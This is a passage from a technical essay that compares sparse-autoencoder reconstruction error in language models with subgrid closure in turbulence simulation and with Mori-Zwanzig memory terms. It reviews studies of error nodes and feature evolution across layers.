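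The small-scale velocity, meaning the true velocity minus the filtered one, is +1 and −1 in the first case. It averages to zero, but the stress is 1 because squares can't cancel. Swapping the two points reverses the small-scale velocity but doesn't change the stress. *The 'Multifractal Model' of Turbulence and A Priori Estimates in Large-Eddy Simulation* defines the "subgrid field" as the part of the velocity that the filter removes, and the stress as a quadratic function of the velocity. Simulating the large eddies requires the stress, but not a reconstruction of the small eddies. Any part of the stress that is the same everywhere can also be left out, because it exerts no force.

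### How good can a closure model be?

A closure model for large-eddy simulation estimates τ from ū alone. The classic one, which Joseph Smagorinsky proposed in 1963 for simulating air currents in the atmosphere, treats the small eddies as extra friction:

τ ≈ −2νₑS, with νₑ = (cΔ)²|S|

S is the rate of strain of the filtered velocity, which measures how fast neighbouring parts of the flow stretch or slide past each other. Δ is the filter width and c is a fitted constant. The formula leaves out a part of the stress that acts like a pressure. The model adds more friction where the large-scale flow is strongly sheared, so it removes more energy from the large eddies there.

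Small eddies mostly take energy from large ones, but in places they return some of it, which is called backscatter. Smagorinsky's formula cannot represent this as long as νₑ is positive. More flexible closures can, but they risk instability. Sanderse, Stinis and colleagues, in *Scientific machine learning for closure models in multiscale problems*, describe a learned closure that gave unstable results until its designers clipped its output to limit backscatter.

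Langford and Moser's *Optimal LES formulations for isotropic turbulence* (1999) describes the best closure that could exist. Imagine collecting every real flow whose filtered velocity matches the simulation's current one. The small eddies differ from flow to flow, so the subgrid forces differ too. The ideal closure is the average of those forces. In notation close to that of Moser (2003), it is

m(w) = ⟨M | ū = w⟩

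where M is the true subgrid term, w is the simulation's current velocity field, and the brackets denote an average over real flows with ū = w. A simulation that used this closure would reproduce exactly all the statistics of the filtered velocity at any single time, including how velocities at different points vary together. It would also have the smallest possible error in the instantaneous rate of change. Researchers can't compute the average directly, so practical closures can only approximate it.

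Moreau, Teytaud and Bertoglio, in *Optimal estimation for Large-Eddy Simulation of turbulence*, prove in a few lines that the average has the smallest error. Let γ be the unknown quantity, π the resolved variables that a closure uses, and g(π) any closure built from them. The mean squared error then splits in two:

⟨(γ − g(π))²⟩ = ⟨(γ − ⟨γ|π⟩)²⟩ + ⟨(⟨γ|π⟩ − g(π))²⟩

The first term on the right does not contain g, so no closure that uses only π can reduce it. Moreau and his co-authors call it the irreducible error. It is zero only if π determines γ exactly, which is the condition for a closed description. The second term is zero only when g is the conditional average.

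In turbulence, the irreducible error seems to be very large. Langford and Moser computed a series of increasingly complex approximations to the ideal closure, using turbulence that is statistically the same in every direction and driven by a steady force. In every case, the error in the subgrid force was nearly as large as the force itself. They suspected that the same might be true of the ideal closure, which they could not compute. The approximations did exactly reproduce the rate at which large eddies of each size lose energy to small ones. In an earlier report, *Optimal large-eddy simulation formulations for isotropic turbulence* (1998), they concluded that estimates based on a single point could predict almost nothing about the small eddies' effect apart from this energy loss.

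These closures nevertheless work well in simulations. In *Optimal large-eddy simulation results for isotropic turbulence*, Langford and Moser (2004) compared simulations that used them with full simulations filtered afterwards, and found close agreement on how much energy eddies of each size contain and on the typical velocity differences between points. A closure can get the force badly wrong at each place and moment and still produce a flow with the right statistics, because those statistics depend heavily on the average loss of energy.

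### The same derivation for a layer of a language model

Sanderse and colleagues define the closure term in a way that doesn't depend on fluids. Let F be the full equations and A any operation that reduces the full state to a coarser one. The closure term is

C = A(F(u)) − F(A(u))

The subgrid term is the difference between applying the full equations before reducing the result and applying the equations to an already reduced state. For the Navier-Stokes equations, this gives the spatial derivative of the subgrid stress τ.

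The turbulence papers don't discuss SAEs. The mapping that follows is an inference from the two sets of definitions, and no experiment has tested how far it holds. Let F now be the map from activations at one layer to activations at the next, and let E′ be the encoder of the next layer's SAE. With constant offsets left out, an activation is Dz + e, so the features at the next layer are

z′ = E′(F(Dz + e))

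A description that contained only features would have to calculate E′(F(Dz)) instead. The closure term is the difference:

C = E′(F(Dz + e)) − E′(F(Dz))

| Turbulence | Language model |
|---|---|
| Velocity u | Activation x |
| Filtered velocity ū | Reconstruction Dz |
| Small-scale velocity, u − ū | SAE error e |
| Subgrid stress and the force it exerts | Closure term C |
| Closure model, an estimate from ū | An estimate of C from z |

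In this mapping, the SAE error e corresponds to the small eddies, and its effect C on the next layer's features corresponds to the stress. The FVU is comparable to the share of a flow's energy that the small eddies contain. That share is a poor guide to the stress because it doesn't measure how the eddies act on the rest of the flow. The substitution test comes closer to measuring C because it measures an effect of removing e, but on the model's final predictions rather than on the next layer's features.

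The transcoder error y − ŷ fits a different row of the table. It enters the residual stream directly, just as the subgrid force enters the equation for ū, so it is the closest match to a subgrid force among the quantities that circuit-tracing papers report.

Even so, the two have different causes. The subgrid force corrects for applying the right physical law to incomplete data, and it would vanish on a fine enough grid. A transcoder's encoder reads the whole activation, so its errors come from imitating the layer imperfectly.

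Under this mapping, the local replacement models that Ameisen and colleagues use also resemble a coarse flow simulation supplied with a recorded subgrid force. The force is recorded at every place and time in a full simulation of the same flow. With this record, the coarse simulation would reproduce the large eddies however crude its grid, but it would need a new recording for any other flow.

### An example with one neuron

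Suppose a neuron in the next layer computes

y = ReLU(a + b − 1)

where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The features supply a, and b comes from the SAE error. Let a be 0.9, and let b be 0.3 or −0.3 with equal probability whatever the value of a.

The true output is 0.2 when b is positive and 0 when b is negative. Without b, the neuron's input is −0.1 and its output is 0. The closure term is therefore 0.2 half the time and 0 the other half. The best closure adds the average, 0.1, so the result is still wrong by 0.1 every time. This reduces the mean squared error from 0.02 to 0.01, and no closure that uses only a can reduce it further.

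The best estimate of b is zero, because b is as likely to be positive as negative. Passing that estimate through the neuron gives 0, which is no better than ignoring b. The closure improves on this because it estimates the effect of b, which has a nonzero average. Similarly, the small-scale velocities in the two-point flow cancelled but still produced a nonzero stress.

The best closure also depends on a:

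| a | True output | Output from features alone | Best closure adds | Remaining scatter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 or 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 or 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1.5 | 0.8 or 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 |

When a is 0.5, the neuron stays off whatever b is, so the description is closed. When a is 1.5, the neuron is on in both cases and passes b straight through. The average effect of b is zero there, so a closure can't help, even though the scatter is largest. A closure is useful only near the threshold, where the best one rises from 0 at a = 0.7 to 0.15 at a = 1 and falls back to 0 at a = 1.3.

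### What a closure model for features would have to predict

A closure model may use only z, so the high scores that Engels and colleagues obtained by predicting the error from the full activation do not show that such a model exists. Predicting e from x is like calculating the subgrid stress from the complete velocity field, which is always possible but does not help a simulation that stores only ū. Their prediction of the nonlinear error from the SAE's own reconstruction does meet the condition. But its target was e, and as the neuron shows, a prediction of e can be useless even when its effect can be usefully predicted. The reverse can also happen, if later layers ignore the predictable part of e.

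A direct test would run the model on a large sample of text and record z at one layer and z′ at the next. It would then run the next layer again from the reconstruction alone and subtract the resulting features from z′ to get C for each token. Finally, it would train a flexible network to predict C from z and measure the network's error on new text. Since attention mixes tokens, z should include the features at earlier positions too. No published SAE study appears to report this measurement.

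Moreau and colleagues did the equivalent for a substance carried by a turbulent flow. With few variables, they divided the possible values into cells and averaged the unknown quantity within each cell. With more than three, they trained neural networks, which would be the only practical choice for thousands of features. They chose the cell size or network size by its error on held-out data. The resulting error estimate shows how useful a set of variables is before anyone chooses a formula for the closure. For an SAE, it would be an upper limit on the irreducible error, up to sampling error, because a better predictor might lower it.

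They also prove that if one set of variables can be computed from another, the first set's irreducible error is at least as large as the second's. With a fixed dictionary and encoder, the 50 strongest features can be computed from the 100 strongest, so raising k from 50 to 100 cannot make the next layer's features less predictable. This guarantee doesn't extend to a wider SAE trained separately, because it learns a new set of features, and the old strengths can't generally be computed from the new ones.

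A good score on recorded data would not show that the closure works in use. Sanderse and colleagues warn that a closure can fit recorded data very accurately and then drift or become unstable in a running simulation. One reason is that its inputs then differ from its training data. Transcoders in a full replacement model have the same problem. Turbulence modellers have tried adding noise to the training data to make closures more stable. They also train closures on the results of running the simulation. Lindsey and colleagues did something comparable when they fine-tuned transcoders on the replacement model's predictions.

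Langford and Moser's closures show the opposite pattern, fitting the subgrid force poorly at each moment but giving good results in simulation. That success is less encouraging for SAEs, because an engineer usually wants the statistics of a flow, whereas someone tracing a circuit wants to know why the model produced a particular word on a particular prompt. In the neuron example, the best closure gives 0.1 on every prompt, which is the correct average but never the actual value, so it doesn't show whether the neuron was on.

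The guarantee about statistics doesn't carry over to layers either. A fluid changes continuously, and over an instant the distribution of its large-scale velocities shifts by an amount that depends only on the average force at each velocity. A layer changes the features in one finite step, so the spread of possible outcomes matters too. The neuron's true output has a mean of 0.1 and varies between 0 and 0.2, while the output with the closure has the same mean but does not vary. The guarantee would hold approximately for a network only if each layer changed the features by a very small amount.

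### Leakage through linear layers

In large-eddy simulation, the subgrid stress comes entirely from the product of velocities. Without that term, the filtered velocity would obey a closed equation, and the small eddies would not affect the large ones.

SAE errors can affect later features even when the layer between them is linear. If F is a matrix M, the next activation is MDz + Me, and the second term changes the next layer's features whenever the next encoder responds to it. This happens even if the layer does nothing, because the residual stream carries e forward unchanged. If the second layer's SAE has a feature for an activation's third entry and the first layer's SAE doesn't, a feature appears at the second layer that no feature at the first can explain, even though the model has computed nothing in between.

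In the fluid equations, the linear terms don't cause this leakage because the filter is the same at every moment and commutes with them. Two SAEs trained at different layers need not commute with the matrices between them, so those matrices can carry the unresolved part of an activation into the resolved part. Choosing features for which linear operations never do this would remove this source of leakage, but SAE training doesn't require it.

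### Errors that the encoder makes

Unlike the small eddies, which are part of the flow, an SAE error can include something that was never meaningfully in the activation. In the three-dimensional example at the start, an SAE with k = 2 counted the same content twice and reconstructed (3, 4, 1) as (3, 8, 0). The error, (0, −4, 1), contains a −4 that only cancels the encoder's mistake.

Suppose the next layer leaves the activation unchanged and we use the same SAE there. From the true activation, the encoder gives features 2 and 4 strengths of 4 and 5. From the reconstruction (3, 8, 0), it gives them strengths of 8 and 8.2. The closure term for those two features is therefore −4 and −3.2, which entirely corrects for double counting and represents no missing concept.

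Fluid simulations also introduce numerical error when they calculate derivatives on a grid, and engineers treat it separately from the subgrid stress. With simple methods, this error can be as large as the effect of the small eddies unless the filter is considerably wider than the grid spacing. The error that an SAE introduces is more like this numerical error than like a stress. If Engels and colleagues are right that introduced error makes up most of the nonlinear error, then a substantial part of e has no counterpart among the small eddies. A closure model might still correct for this part, perhaps more easily than for missing concepts, because the encoder's mistakes depend partly on which features it activates.

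### Physical laws and universal small eddies

Turbulence modellers can also use physical constraints that have no known equivalent in language models. Silvis and colleagues list properties of the Navier-Stokes equations and the true stresses that a closure should preserve. For example, it should give the same physics for an observer moving at constant velocity, and its stress should shrink near a wall as real stresses do. These requirements rule out many formulas before anyone fits them to data, but Silvis and colleagues found that some of them conflict and that the existing models they examined did not satisfy them all.

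Energy is the most important case. Langford and Moser's closures predicted little about the subgrid force except the rate at which it drains energy, and this was enough for good simulations. Nobody has identified a comparable quantity in the residual stream. A transformer's layers don't conserve the squared length of an activation, which is an obvious candidate, and there's no evidence that getting its average change right would make the model's predictions right.

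Turbulence modellers can also rely to some extent on Kolmogorov's theory that the small eddies in a strongly turbulent flow have much the same statistics whatever stirred it. Haselbacher, Moser and colleagues (2002), in *Toward optimal LES on unstructured meshes*, use the theory to supply the correlations that an optimal closure needs. Earlier optimal closures had to take these correlations from a full simulation, which is impossible for the complicated, highly turbulent flows engineers most want to study.

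No comparable theory describes SAE errors. The evidence suggests that they depend heavily on the text. The GPT-2 SAEs that Anders and Bloom tested broke down on passages longer than those in their training data, and error nodes dominated the graph for a prompt with scrambled words. A closure fitted to ordinary web text could therefore fail on the inputs where researchers most need it.

A weaker kind of regularity might be enough. Engineers often set Smagorinsky's constant by filtering the simulated velocity a second time with a wider filter. They can calculate the stress due to eddies between the two widths, because the simulation contains those eddies. They then assume that the same formula and constant hold for the eddies that the simulation lacks. Similarly, a researcher could take a small SAE and a large one, measure how the features that only the large SAE has affect the next layer,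 fit a rule to predict this effect from the small SAE's features, and apply the rule to what the large SAE misses.

Engels and colleagues found that the length of a small SAE's error predicts the length of a larger SAE's error on the same token. But in the middle layers, a wider SAE removes mainly linear error, so what it still misses may differ in kind from what it newly captures. If so, a rule fitted to one would not apply to the other.

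### Separation of scales

Closure is much easier when the unresolved variables are far faster or smaller than the resolved ones. *Multiscale model reduction for incompressible flows* (2022) describes a family of closure methods that all assume this. One of them, adiabatic elimination, removes fast variables that settle almost immediately to values set by the slow ones. These variables can be dropped because they are effectively functions of the resolved ones. The equivalent for an SAE would be a reconstruction error that the features determine.

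Turbulence doesn't offer this advantage. Sanderse and colleagues place fluid flows among the problems with a continuous range of scales and no clear gap between large and small. No such gap has been demonstrated in SAEs either, which is a reason to expect closure to be hard. But eddies have sizes, and a filter keeps everything above a certain width, so engineers know what sort of motion they have dropped. An SAE keeps whatever lets it reconstruct activations with few active features. This tends to favour common concepts over rare ones, but the missing concepts aren't smaller or faster versions of the learned ones.

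Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, consider what "scale" could mean in a neural network. They draw on renormalisation, a set of methods physicists use to average out fine detail and track how the remaining description changes. Their paper is a research proposal and does not test its ideas on a trained model. They expect the comparison with physics to be "a rich analogy rather than a strict correspondence".

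They distinguish two kinds of cutoff. An implicit cutoff comes from the network, which has limited resources and learns structure in its data only down to some level of detail. This is a conjecture, and their indirect evidence is that activations vary very little in many directions. An explicit cutoff comes from the researcher's tool, such as an SAE's sparsity and dictionary size. They think a good explicit cutoff should line up with the implicit one, so that the finest features in the description are the finest the network has learned. A researcher may choose a coarser description, but then has to show that the omitted detail doesn't matter.

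In these terms, the SAE error could contain detail from either side of the implicit cutoff. Error below the cutoff would be variation that the network treats as noise, and removing it would do no harm. Error above it would be structure that the network has learned but the SAE has dropped. Loss rises when researchers remove the error, which implies that much of it is not harmless noise. But the encoder's own mistakes also raise the loss, so the rise doesn't show that everything other than harmless noise is learned structure.

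Greenspan and colleagues want a cutoff to come with a guarantee that, once the coarse description is fixed, changes confined to the discarded part can't alter a chosen behaviour by more than a stated amount. They call this separation of scales. It is a weaker requirement than adiabatic elimination, because the features don't have to determine e as long as no possible e could change the behaviour by much. They argue that current interpretability tools can't give guarantees about what they miss.

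If removing fine detail does damage a model's performance, they list several possible reasons. The method may order detail along the wrong scale, put the cutoff in the wrong place, or use a measure of importance that doesn't reflect what the computation depends on. Or a component that looks negligible may have a decisive effect on large-scale behaviour. The tests on SAEs do not show which of these applies. If the only problem were a cutoff that is too coarse, a larger dictionary should eventually fix it, but the constant term in OpenAI's scaling formula is some evidence that more features alone would not. The neuron that depended on 4% of an activation's squared length is an invented example of the last kind, and such a case would be hard to find in a real model from the size of the error.

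Average scores can't provide the guarantee either. The loss increase in a substitution test is a mean over many tokens, so a large effect on one prompt in a million would barely change it. To establish separation of scales, researchers would have to search for the most damaging errors that real inputs can produce and show that even these change the model's behaviour only slightly.

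## Does the error act like memory carried from layer to layer?

The features at one layer may not determine the features at the next, but features at earlier layers could supply some of the missing information. Suppose the MLP at layer 10 uses an active feature to compute a result that the SAE at layer 11 has no feature for. That result becomes part of the SAE error at layer 11. If it then activates a feature at layer 12, we can predict that feature better from the features at layers 10 and 11 than from those at layer 11 alone.

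Physicists call this a memory effect. The Mori-Zwanzig formalism, a technique from statistical mechanics, rewrites the equations of a complete system as an exact equation for the resolved variables. This equation gives their next value as the sum of a term that depends on their present value, a memory term that depends on their past values, and a remainder that depends on the initial values of the unresolved variables.

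### Eliminating a hidden variable

Two numbers are enough to show how this works. Let a be the resolved variable and b the unresolved one, with

a(n+1) = p·a(n) + q·b(n)

b(n+1) = r·a(n) + s·b(n)

The second equation gives b(1) = r·a(0) + s·b(0). Applying it again gives b(2) = r·a(1) + s·r·a(0) + s²·b(0). After n steps,

b(n) = r·[a(n−1) + s·a(n−2) + … + s^(n−1)·a(0)] + s^n·b(0)

Substituting this into the first equation removes b, apart from its starting value:

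a(n+1) = p·a(n) + q·r·[a(n−1) + s·a(n−2) + … + s^(n−1)·a(0)] + q·s^n·b(0)

The middle part is the memory term. Each contribution leaves the resolved variable through r, stays in the unresolved variable for some number of steps, is multiplied by s at each step, and returns through q. The last part is the remainder, which physicists often call the noise term. They rarely know the starting values of the unresolved variables, so they treat the term as random, although this system is deterministic.

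With q = 0.5 and r = 0.4, the weights on past values depend only on s:

| s | Weight on a(n−1) | a(n−2) | a(n−3) | a(n−10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.0004 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.162 | 0.077 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

When s = 0.5, we could ignore everything more than a few steps back. When s = 1, a value from ten steps ago counts as much as one from the step before last. The residual stream resembles the s = 1 case because it carries its contents forward unless a layer changes them. The remainder likewise fades when s is below 1 and stays at 0.5·b(0) when s equals 1.

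The memory term also vanishes if r is zero. The unresolved variable can still affect a through q, but only through its initial value. For an SAE, this would mean that the error carries content from the input text that no feature ever represented. This isn't memory, because memory requires information that was once in the features to pass through the error.

### The identity holds for any choice of features

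Suppose p = 0.6 and s = 0.5, with q and r as before. Each step then moves 40% of a into b and 50% of b into a, so a + b never changes. A researcher who tracks only a needs a memory term to describe this system, but one who tracks a + b does not.

The identity is a rearrangement of the equations, so it holds for any variables we keep, whether they are excellent features, poor ones, or a few random neurons. We therefore learn nothing about SAEs in particular from the fact that an SAE description has a memory term. The empirical questions are how large the term is, how quickly it decays with distance, and whether a simple rule can predict it.

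Even the weights in the formula don't determine how useful the past values are. If a starts at 1 and b at 0, the next values of a are 0.6, 0.56 and 0.556. The present term supplies only 0.336 of the last value, and memory supplies the other 0.22. By then, however, b has settled at very nearly 0.8 times a. From that point on, a(n+1) is almost equal to a(n), so the past values add almost no information once the present value is known, even though the memory weights are still 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05.

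Features at neighbouring layers of a language model overlap heavily, so earlier features could improve a prediction simply because it underuses the present ones. Measuring memory therefore requires testing how much earlier features add to a prediction that already makes the best use of the present ones.

### Layers as time steps

Venturi and Li (2022), in *The Mori-Zwanzig formulation of deep learning*, apply the formalism to neural networks by treating each layer as a step in time. They credit earlier work with deriving the identity for discrete steps, but those derivations assumed a system that follows the same rule at every step. Each layer of a network has its own weights, so Venturi and Li let the rule change from step to step. In the two-number system, p, q, r and s would then depend on the layer, and the weight on an earlier value a(m) would be

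q(n)·s(n−1)·…·s(m+1)·r(m)

The memory of a network therefore has no single decay curve, and every pair of layers needs its own weight.

Layers are also nonlinear, so single numbers can't describe them. Venturi and Li handle this by applying the formalism to functions of the activations instead of the activations themselves. Suppose v is a function of the activation at one layer. We can also calculate its value from the activation at the previous layer, by applying the later layer first. This converts v into a function of the previous layer's activation. The conversion is linear in v even when the layer is nonlinear, because converting the sum of two functions gives the sum of their converted versions.

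Let R be this conversion, P a projection that keeps the resolved part of a function, and Q = 1 − P the projection that keeps the rest. With g(n) as the function at step n, the identity becomes

g(n+1) = R P g(n) + R Σ Φ(n,m) P g(m) + R Φ(n,0) Q g(0)

where the sum runs over all steps m before n. The operator Φ(n,m) applies R and then Q at every step from m to n, so it follows content only while it stays unresolved. The three terms are the present, the memory and the remainder, as before.

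The comparison with SAE features is limited because Venturi and Li mostly analyze an equation that runs backward through the network, from output to input. In this equation, g(n) is the network's expected output as a function of the activation n layers before the end, so the "past" consists of layers nearer the output. They also give a forward version for the probability distribution of the activations. Their results therefore show when unresolved content fades in a layered network, but they don't directly measure how early features influence late ones.

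Their simplest example is a network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons and no randomness. Each neuron applies tanh, which is nearly a straight line for small inputs and flattens out at −1 and 1 for large ones. They define the resolved part as the best linear approximation of the output as a function of the first hidden layer's activation. The memory term comes from the curvature that this approximation misses.

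When Venturi and Li kept the second layer's weights small during training, tanh stayed in the range where it is nearly linear, and the missed part was only 0.00075 times as large as the function they started from. The second layer was then almost redundant, and replacing it with the linear approximation would cut the number of parameters from 480 to 61. But they warn that ordinary training, which doesn't limit the weights, doesn't guarantee a small memory term.

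A network with no memory is, in their sense, essentially a one-layer network. This suggests that we shouldn't always expect or want a small memory term. If the resolved part consists of a few simple functions, a network that makes good use of its depth will probably have a large memory term, because its later layers compute things those functions can't express.

### When does unresolved content fade?

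Venturi and Li show that memory decays whenever each layer satisfies

‖Q R‖ < 1

Checking this condition means applying one layer to a function, discarding the resolved part and comparing the size of the remainder with that of the original. The layer is a contraction if, for every function, the remainder is at most a fixed fraction, less than one, of the original size. If the square of that fraction is at most κ at every layer, the square of the memory operator's size after n layers is at most κ^n. With κ = 0.25, which corresponds to s = 0.5 in the two-number system, unresolved content at least halves at every layer and falls below a thousandth of its original size after ten layers.

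For networks with arbitrary weights, they guarantee the condition by adding random noise to every layer. The proof assumes that each neuron's output lies between −1 and 1 before the noise is added. If the noise is uniform and the layers are very wide, their bound requires a noise range of ±0.5 at the first layer, ±1.5 at the second and ±10.5 at the eleventh. By then the noise can be ten times as large as the largest possible signal. This erases the unresolved content, but it would presumably erase most of what the network had computed too. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so memory could still decay with much less noise or none.

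A transformer meets neither assumption, because it adds no such noise when it runs and its layers don't confine the residual stream to a fixed range. Each layer only adds to the stream. If a layer never writes to some direction, and the resolved part leaves that direction out both before and after the layer, then the direction's contents pass through unchanged and stay unresolved, as with s = 1. The strict inequality fails because this unresolved content doesn't shrink. This argument is an inference from the definition of a contraction, not a result from Venturi and Li, but it suggests that the guarantee doesn't cover an ordinary residual network.

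The memory may still fade when the guarantee fails, because the condition concerns the worst case and typical content may shrink even if some doesn't. A later layer can cancel a vector by writing its opposite. Normalisation also reduces the influence of old content if the residual stream grows. If the stream doubles in length, an unchanged component has half its former weight in the next layer's normalised input.

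Researchers train a separate SAE for each layer, so content leaves the error as soon as a later SAE has a feature for it. If every new SAE had an independent 30% chance of capturing a missing concept, only about 17% of missing concepts would still be in the error after five layers. The chances are probably not independent, though, because SAEs trained the same way on similar activations should tend to miss the same things. Engels and colleagues found that even SAEs of different sizes reconstruct the same tokens badly.

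So content can remain in the error across many layers through the residual stream, but how much does can't be derived mathematically and has to be measured in experiments on trained models.

### Error nodes in a grammatical task

The sparse feature circuits of Marks and colleagues contain error nodes at many layers, and a later group of researchers studied what those nodes might do. They tested Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, on prompts such as "The girls that the assistants hate". The model has to continue with "go" rather than "goes", matching the verb to "girls" even though "assistants" is nearer. The group describes its results as preliminary and partial.

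In the published circuit for this task, the most important error nodes are on the last word, "hate". The residual stream errors on that word form a long chain through the layers, and a feature for plural subjects appears at layer 18. The group proposed that the errors hold intermediate steps in computing that feature.

This would be a case of cross-layer superposition, an idea from researchers at Anthropic. The model spreads a concept over neurons in several layers, each of which adds part of the result to the residual stream. Until the last of these layers has contributed, the stream contains only a partial result, which may not correspond to any recognisable property of the text. An SAE trained on an intermediate layer may have no feature for this partial result and leave it in the error.

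To test the proposal, the group replaced the residual stream errors on the last word with their dataset averages at every layer except the last two. They measured the effect by faithfulness, the share of the model's preference for the correct verb that remains. They then restored selected features at later layers to their original values. If the errors mattered only because they help compute those features, this should recover the lost faithfulness.

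First, though, they had to fix the measure. Faithfulness is a ratio, so it can be enormous or negative when the model has little preference to begin with. They therefore kept only prompts on which the model clearly favoured the correct verb, which reduced the dataset from 50,538 prompts to 16,433. This lowered the average faithfulness of an example circuit of about 1,000 nodes from 0.83 to 0.53. The circuit worked well on about half the prompts and failed almost completely on the rest.

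On the filtered prompts, replacing the errors reduced faithfulness to 0.13. Restoring one plural-subject feature wasn't enough to repair this, so the original proposal was too simple. Restoring about 25 features at layers 18 and 19 raised faithfulness to between 0.75 and 0.9, depending on the version of the experiment. Restoring features at layers 16 and 17 alone had little effect.

The errors at layers 11 to 18 seem to matter most. Replacing only those eight layers' errors lowered faithfulness to about 0.3, while replacing shorter runs of errors before layer 10 mostly left it above 0.8. Removing features from eight consecutive layers did less damage than removing the errors, even when the features had a larger total estimated effect. The group considers such comparisons noisy, partly because other components of a model can compensate when one is removed.

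### What the restoration experiment shows

The experiment is good evidence that errors at middle layers influence particular features at layers 18 and 19, and that the model needs those features to choose the right verb. In the terms of the two-number system, it shows that content returns from b to a, which is the role of q. It doesn't show that the errors matter only through those features. A second route could run through the errors alone, and the experiment would restore one route while leaving the other blocked. The group noted before running the experiment that it could refute the proposal, by failing to restore performance, but could not confirm it.

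The experiment also doesn't show where the errors' content came from. The error acts as memory only if features put something into it, which is the role of r. If the content was there from the start and no feature represented it, its effect belongs to the remainder.

The published circuit gives a hint about this. In it, a connection from a feature to an error is roughly like r in the example, one from an error to a later error is like s, and one from an error to a feature is like q. The group noticed that in the early part of the circuit, error nodes connect mainly to other error nodes and only weakly to features. Taken at face value, this means that the errors carry content forward but take in little from the features along the way, which makes them look more like a remainder than a memory. However, the circuit shows only the strongest connections, and the group warns that it may be reading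 too much into the picture. One error near the end, at layer 24, does receive strong input from two features, but its effect on the verb is opposite to that of the other errors.

The group also considered that the errors may simply contain ordinary concepts the SAEs never learned. The group thought this unlikely, because about a dozen SAEs in a row would have to miss the same concepts, and subject-verb agreement is a very common task. That argument is weaker if SAEs with similar training share the same gaps. Another possibility is that the errors hold an older, redundant mechanism that training never removed, although removing the errors seems to do too much damage for this to be just a backup.

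They also looked for a different kind of intermediate result, such as whether exactly one of two statements about a sentence is true. At first, linear classifiers detected several kinds of information more accurately from the error than from the full activation. When the group trained the classifiers with a better method, all of them became more accurate, and those using the full activation outperformed those using the error. The error probably only seemed to store hidden results because of how the group had first trained the classifiers.

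### Is it only damage from unusual inputs?

A reader of these results suggested a simpler explanation, that removing the errors gives later layers activations unlike any in training. Those layers may then fail to compute the plural-subject features even if the errors contained nothing about plurals. Restoring the features would repair the damage in that case too. The reader suggested testing whether the linear or the nonlinear error was responsible. If only the nonlinear part mattered, its role might just be to keep the activations normal.

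The group thought this was plausible but said it didn't explain another result. When they put the error from a prompt whose subject had the opposite grammatical number into the original prompt, the model shifted towards the other verb form. They would not expect general damage to push the model towards one particular answer. The reader agreed that this made the explanation much weaker, but added that both effects could be present.

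The reply does show that the errors carry information about the prompt, but that information needn't be a missing concept or an intermediate step. If the SAE has a feature for plural subjects but underestimates its strength, the error contains the missing part in the same direction. Moving that error into a singular prompt would push the model towards the plural verb, even though the dictionary already contained the concept. This is plausible because Gemma Scope reconstructions tend to be shorter vectors than the original activations.

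Setting the errors to zero should produce more unusual activations than setting them to their average, and it did do more harm when no features were restored. But when the group also restored features, zeroing the errors gave better results than using their average. With 100 features restored, faithfulness reached 1.0 for layers 16 to 19. The group found this counter-intuitive. If unusual inputs were the whole problem, the damage from zeroing should have been harder to repair.

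Splitting the errors into linear and nonlinear parts would still be worth doing, but it wouldn't completely separate the explanations, because missing concepts can also contribute to the nonlinear part, as in the example of two concepts stored in one number.

### Features that vanish

If features regularly pass into the error, we should be able to observe it happening. Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) looked for this in GPT-2 small in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, using SAEs with 24,576 features at each layer. They recorded the features' activations on 10 million tokens and compared each feature with every feature at the next layer.

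Many features continue almost unchanged from layer to layer. One that responds to words about panic has a close counterpart at each of the next five layers, with correlations between 0.96 and 0.99. In the Mori-Zwanzig equation, features like this belong to the present term, because the current layer predicts them. Some new features also follow from current ones. A feature for Estonia at layer 2 is active almost only when two features at layer 1 are active, one for places in the Baltic region and one for a group of place names, some of them Estonian.

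But if a counterpart must have a correlation of at least 0.95, more than half of the features at each layer appear or disappear, and the figure rises to 80% in later layers. A feature that disappears might be gone from the residual stream, or it might still be there in the part that the next SAE fails to reconstruct.

To distinguish these cases, Balcells and colleagues picked features with no good match at the next layer. For each token on which such a feature was active, they measured how far the next layer's SAE error pointed in the feature's direction. If the feature had moved into the error, the error should have pointed further in that direction when the feature was stronger. They saw no sign of this and concluded that the features probably no longer existed at the next layer, perhaps because they had split or merged with others.

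This is a direct test of one form of r. Every weight in the memory term contains r, so there could be no memory over any distance if nothing passed from the features into the error. Balcells and colleagues show that the most obvious kind of transfer, in which a feature stays where it is and the next SAE misses it, isn't common enough to stand out in their data. Since the residual stream copies its contents forward, the most likely explanation is that the next SAE represents the same content with different features, in which case nothing has moved into the error.

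The test would miss a transfer in which a layer uses a feature to compute something new and writes the result in another direction. Cross-layer superposition predicts this kind of transfer, because there is no reason to expect a partial result to point in the same direction as the features used to compute it. The comparison also pools many features and tokens, so it could have missed a few features that did persist in the error.

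The findings of the two studies therefore conflict less than they first seem to. Balcells and colleagues found no general tendency for old features to end up in the next layer's error. The experiments on Gemma 2 2B, a different and larger model, showed that errors at several layers matter for one grammatical task, but did not establish what those errors contain. Together, the findings make it less likely that the error stores forgotten features. They leave open whether it holds partial results and, if so, how much those results matter outside this task.

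### Measuring memory by regression

A more direct approach is to ask whether the features at earlier layers help predict the closure term, meaning the effect of the SAE error on the next layer's features. Gupta, Schmid and colleagues (2023), in *Mori-Zwanzig Latent Space Koopman Closure for Nonlinear Autoencoder*, provide a template from fluid dynamics. They compress the state of a flow into a few numbers with an autoencoder, and predict the next values g from

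g(n+1) = K·g(n) + Ω₁·g(n−1) + Ω₂·g(n−2) + …

The matrix K gives the contribution of the present, and the matrices Ω give the contributions of the past. In practice, a recurrent neural network learns the memory part. Gupta and colleagues report that the method captures regime changes in the flow around a cylinder, and that on a chaotic equation it gives promising short-term predictions and reliable long-term statistics.

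Their system follows the same rule at every time step, so one set of matrices works for all of them. A language model would need a separate set for each layer, but every token of text provides an example at every layer, so researchers can collect as many examples as they are willing to compute.

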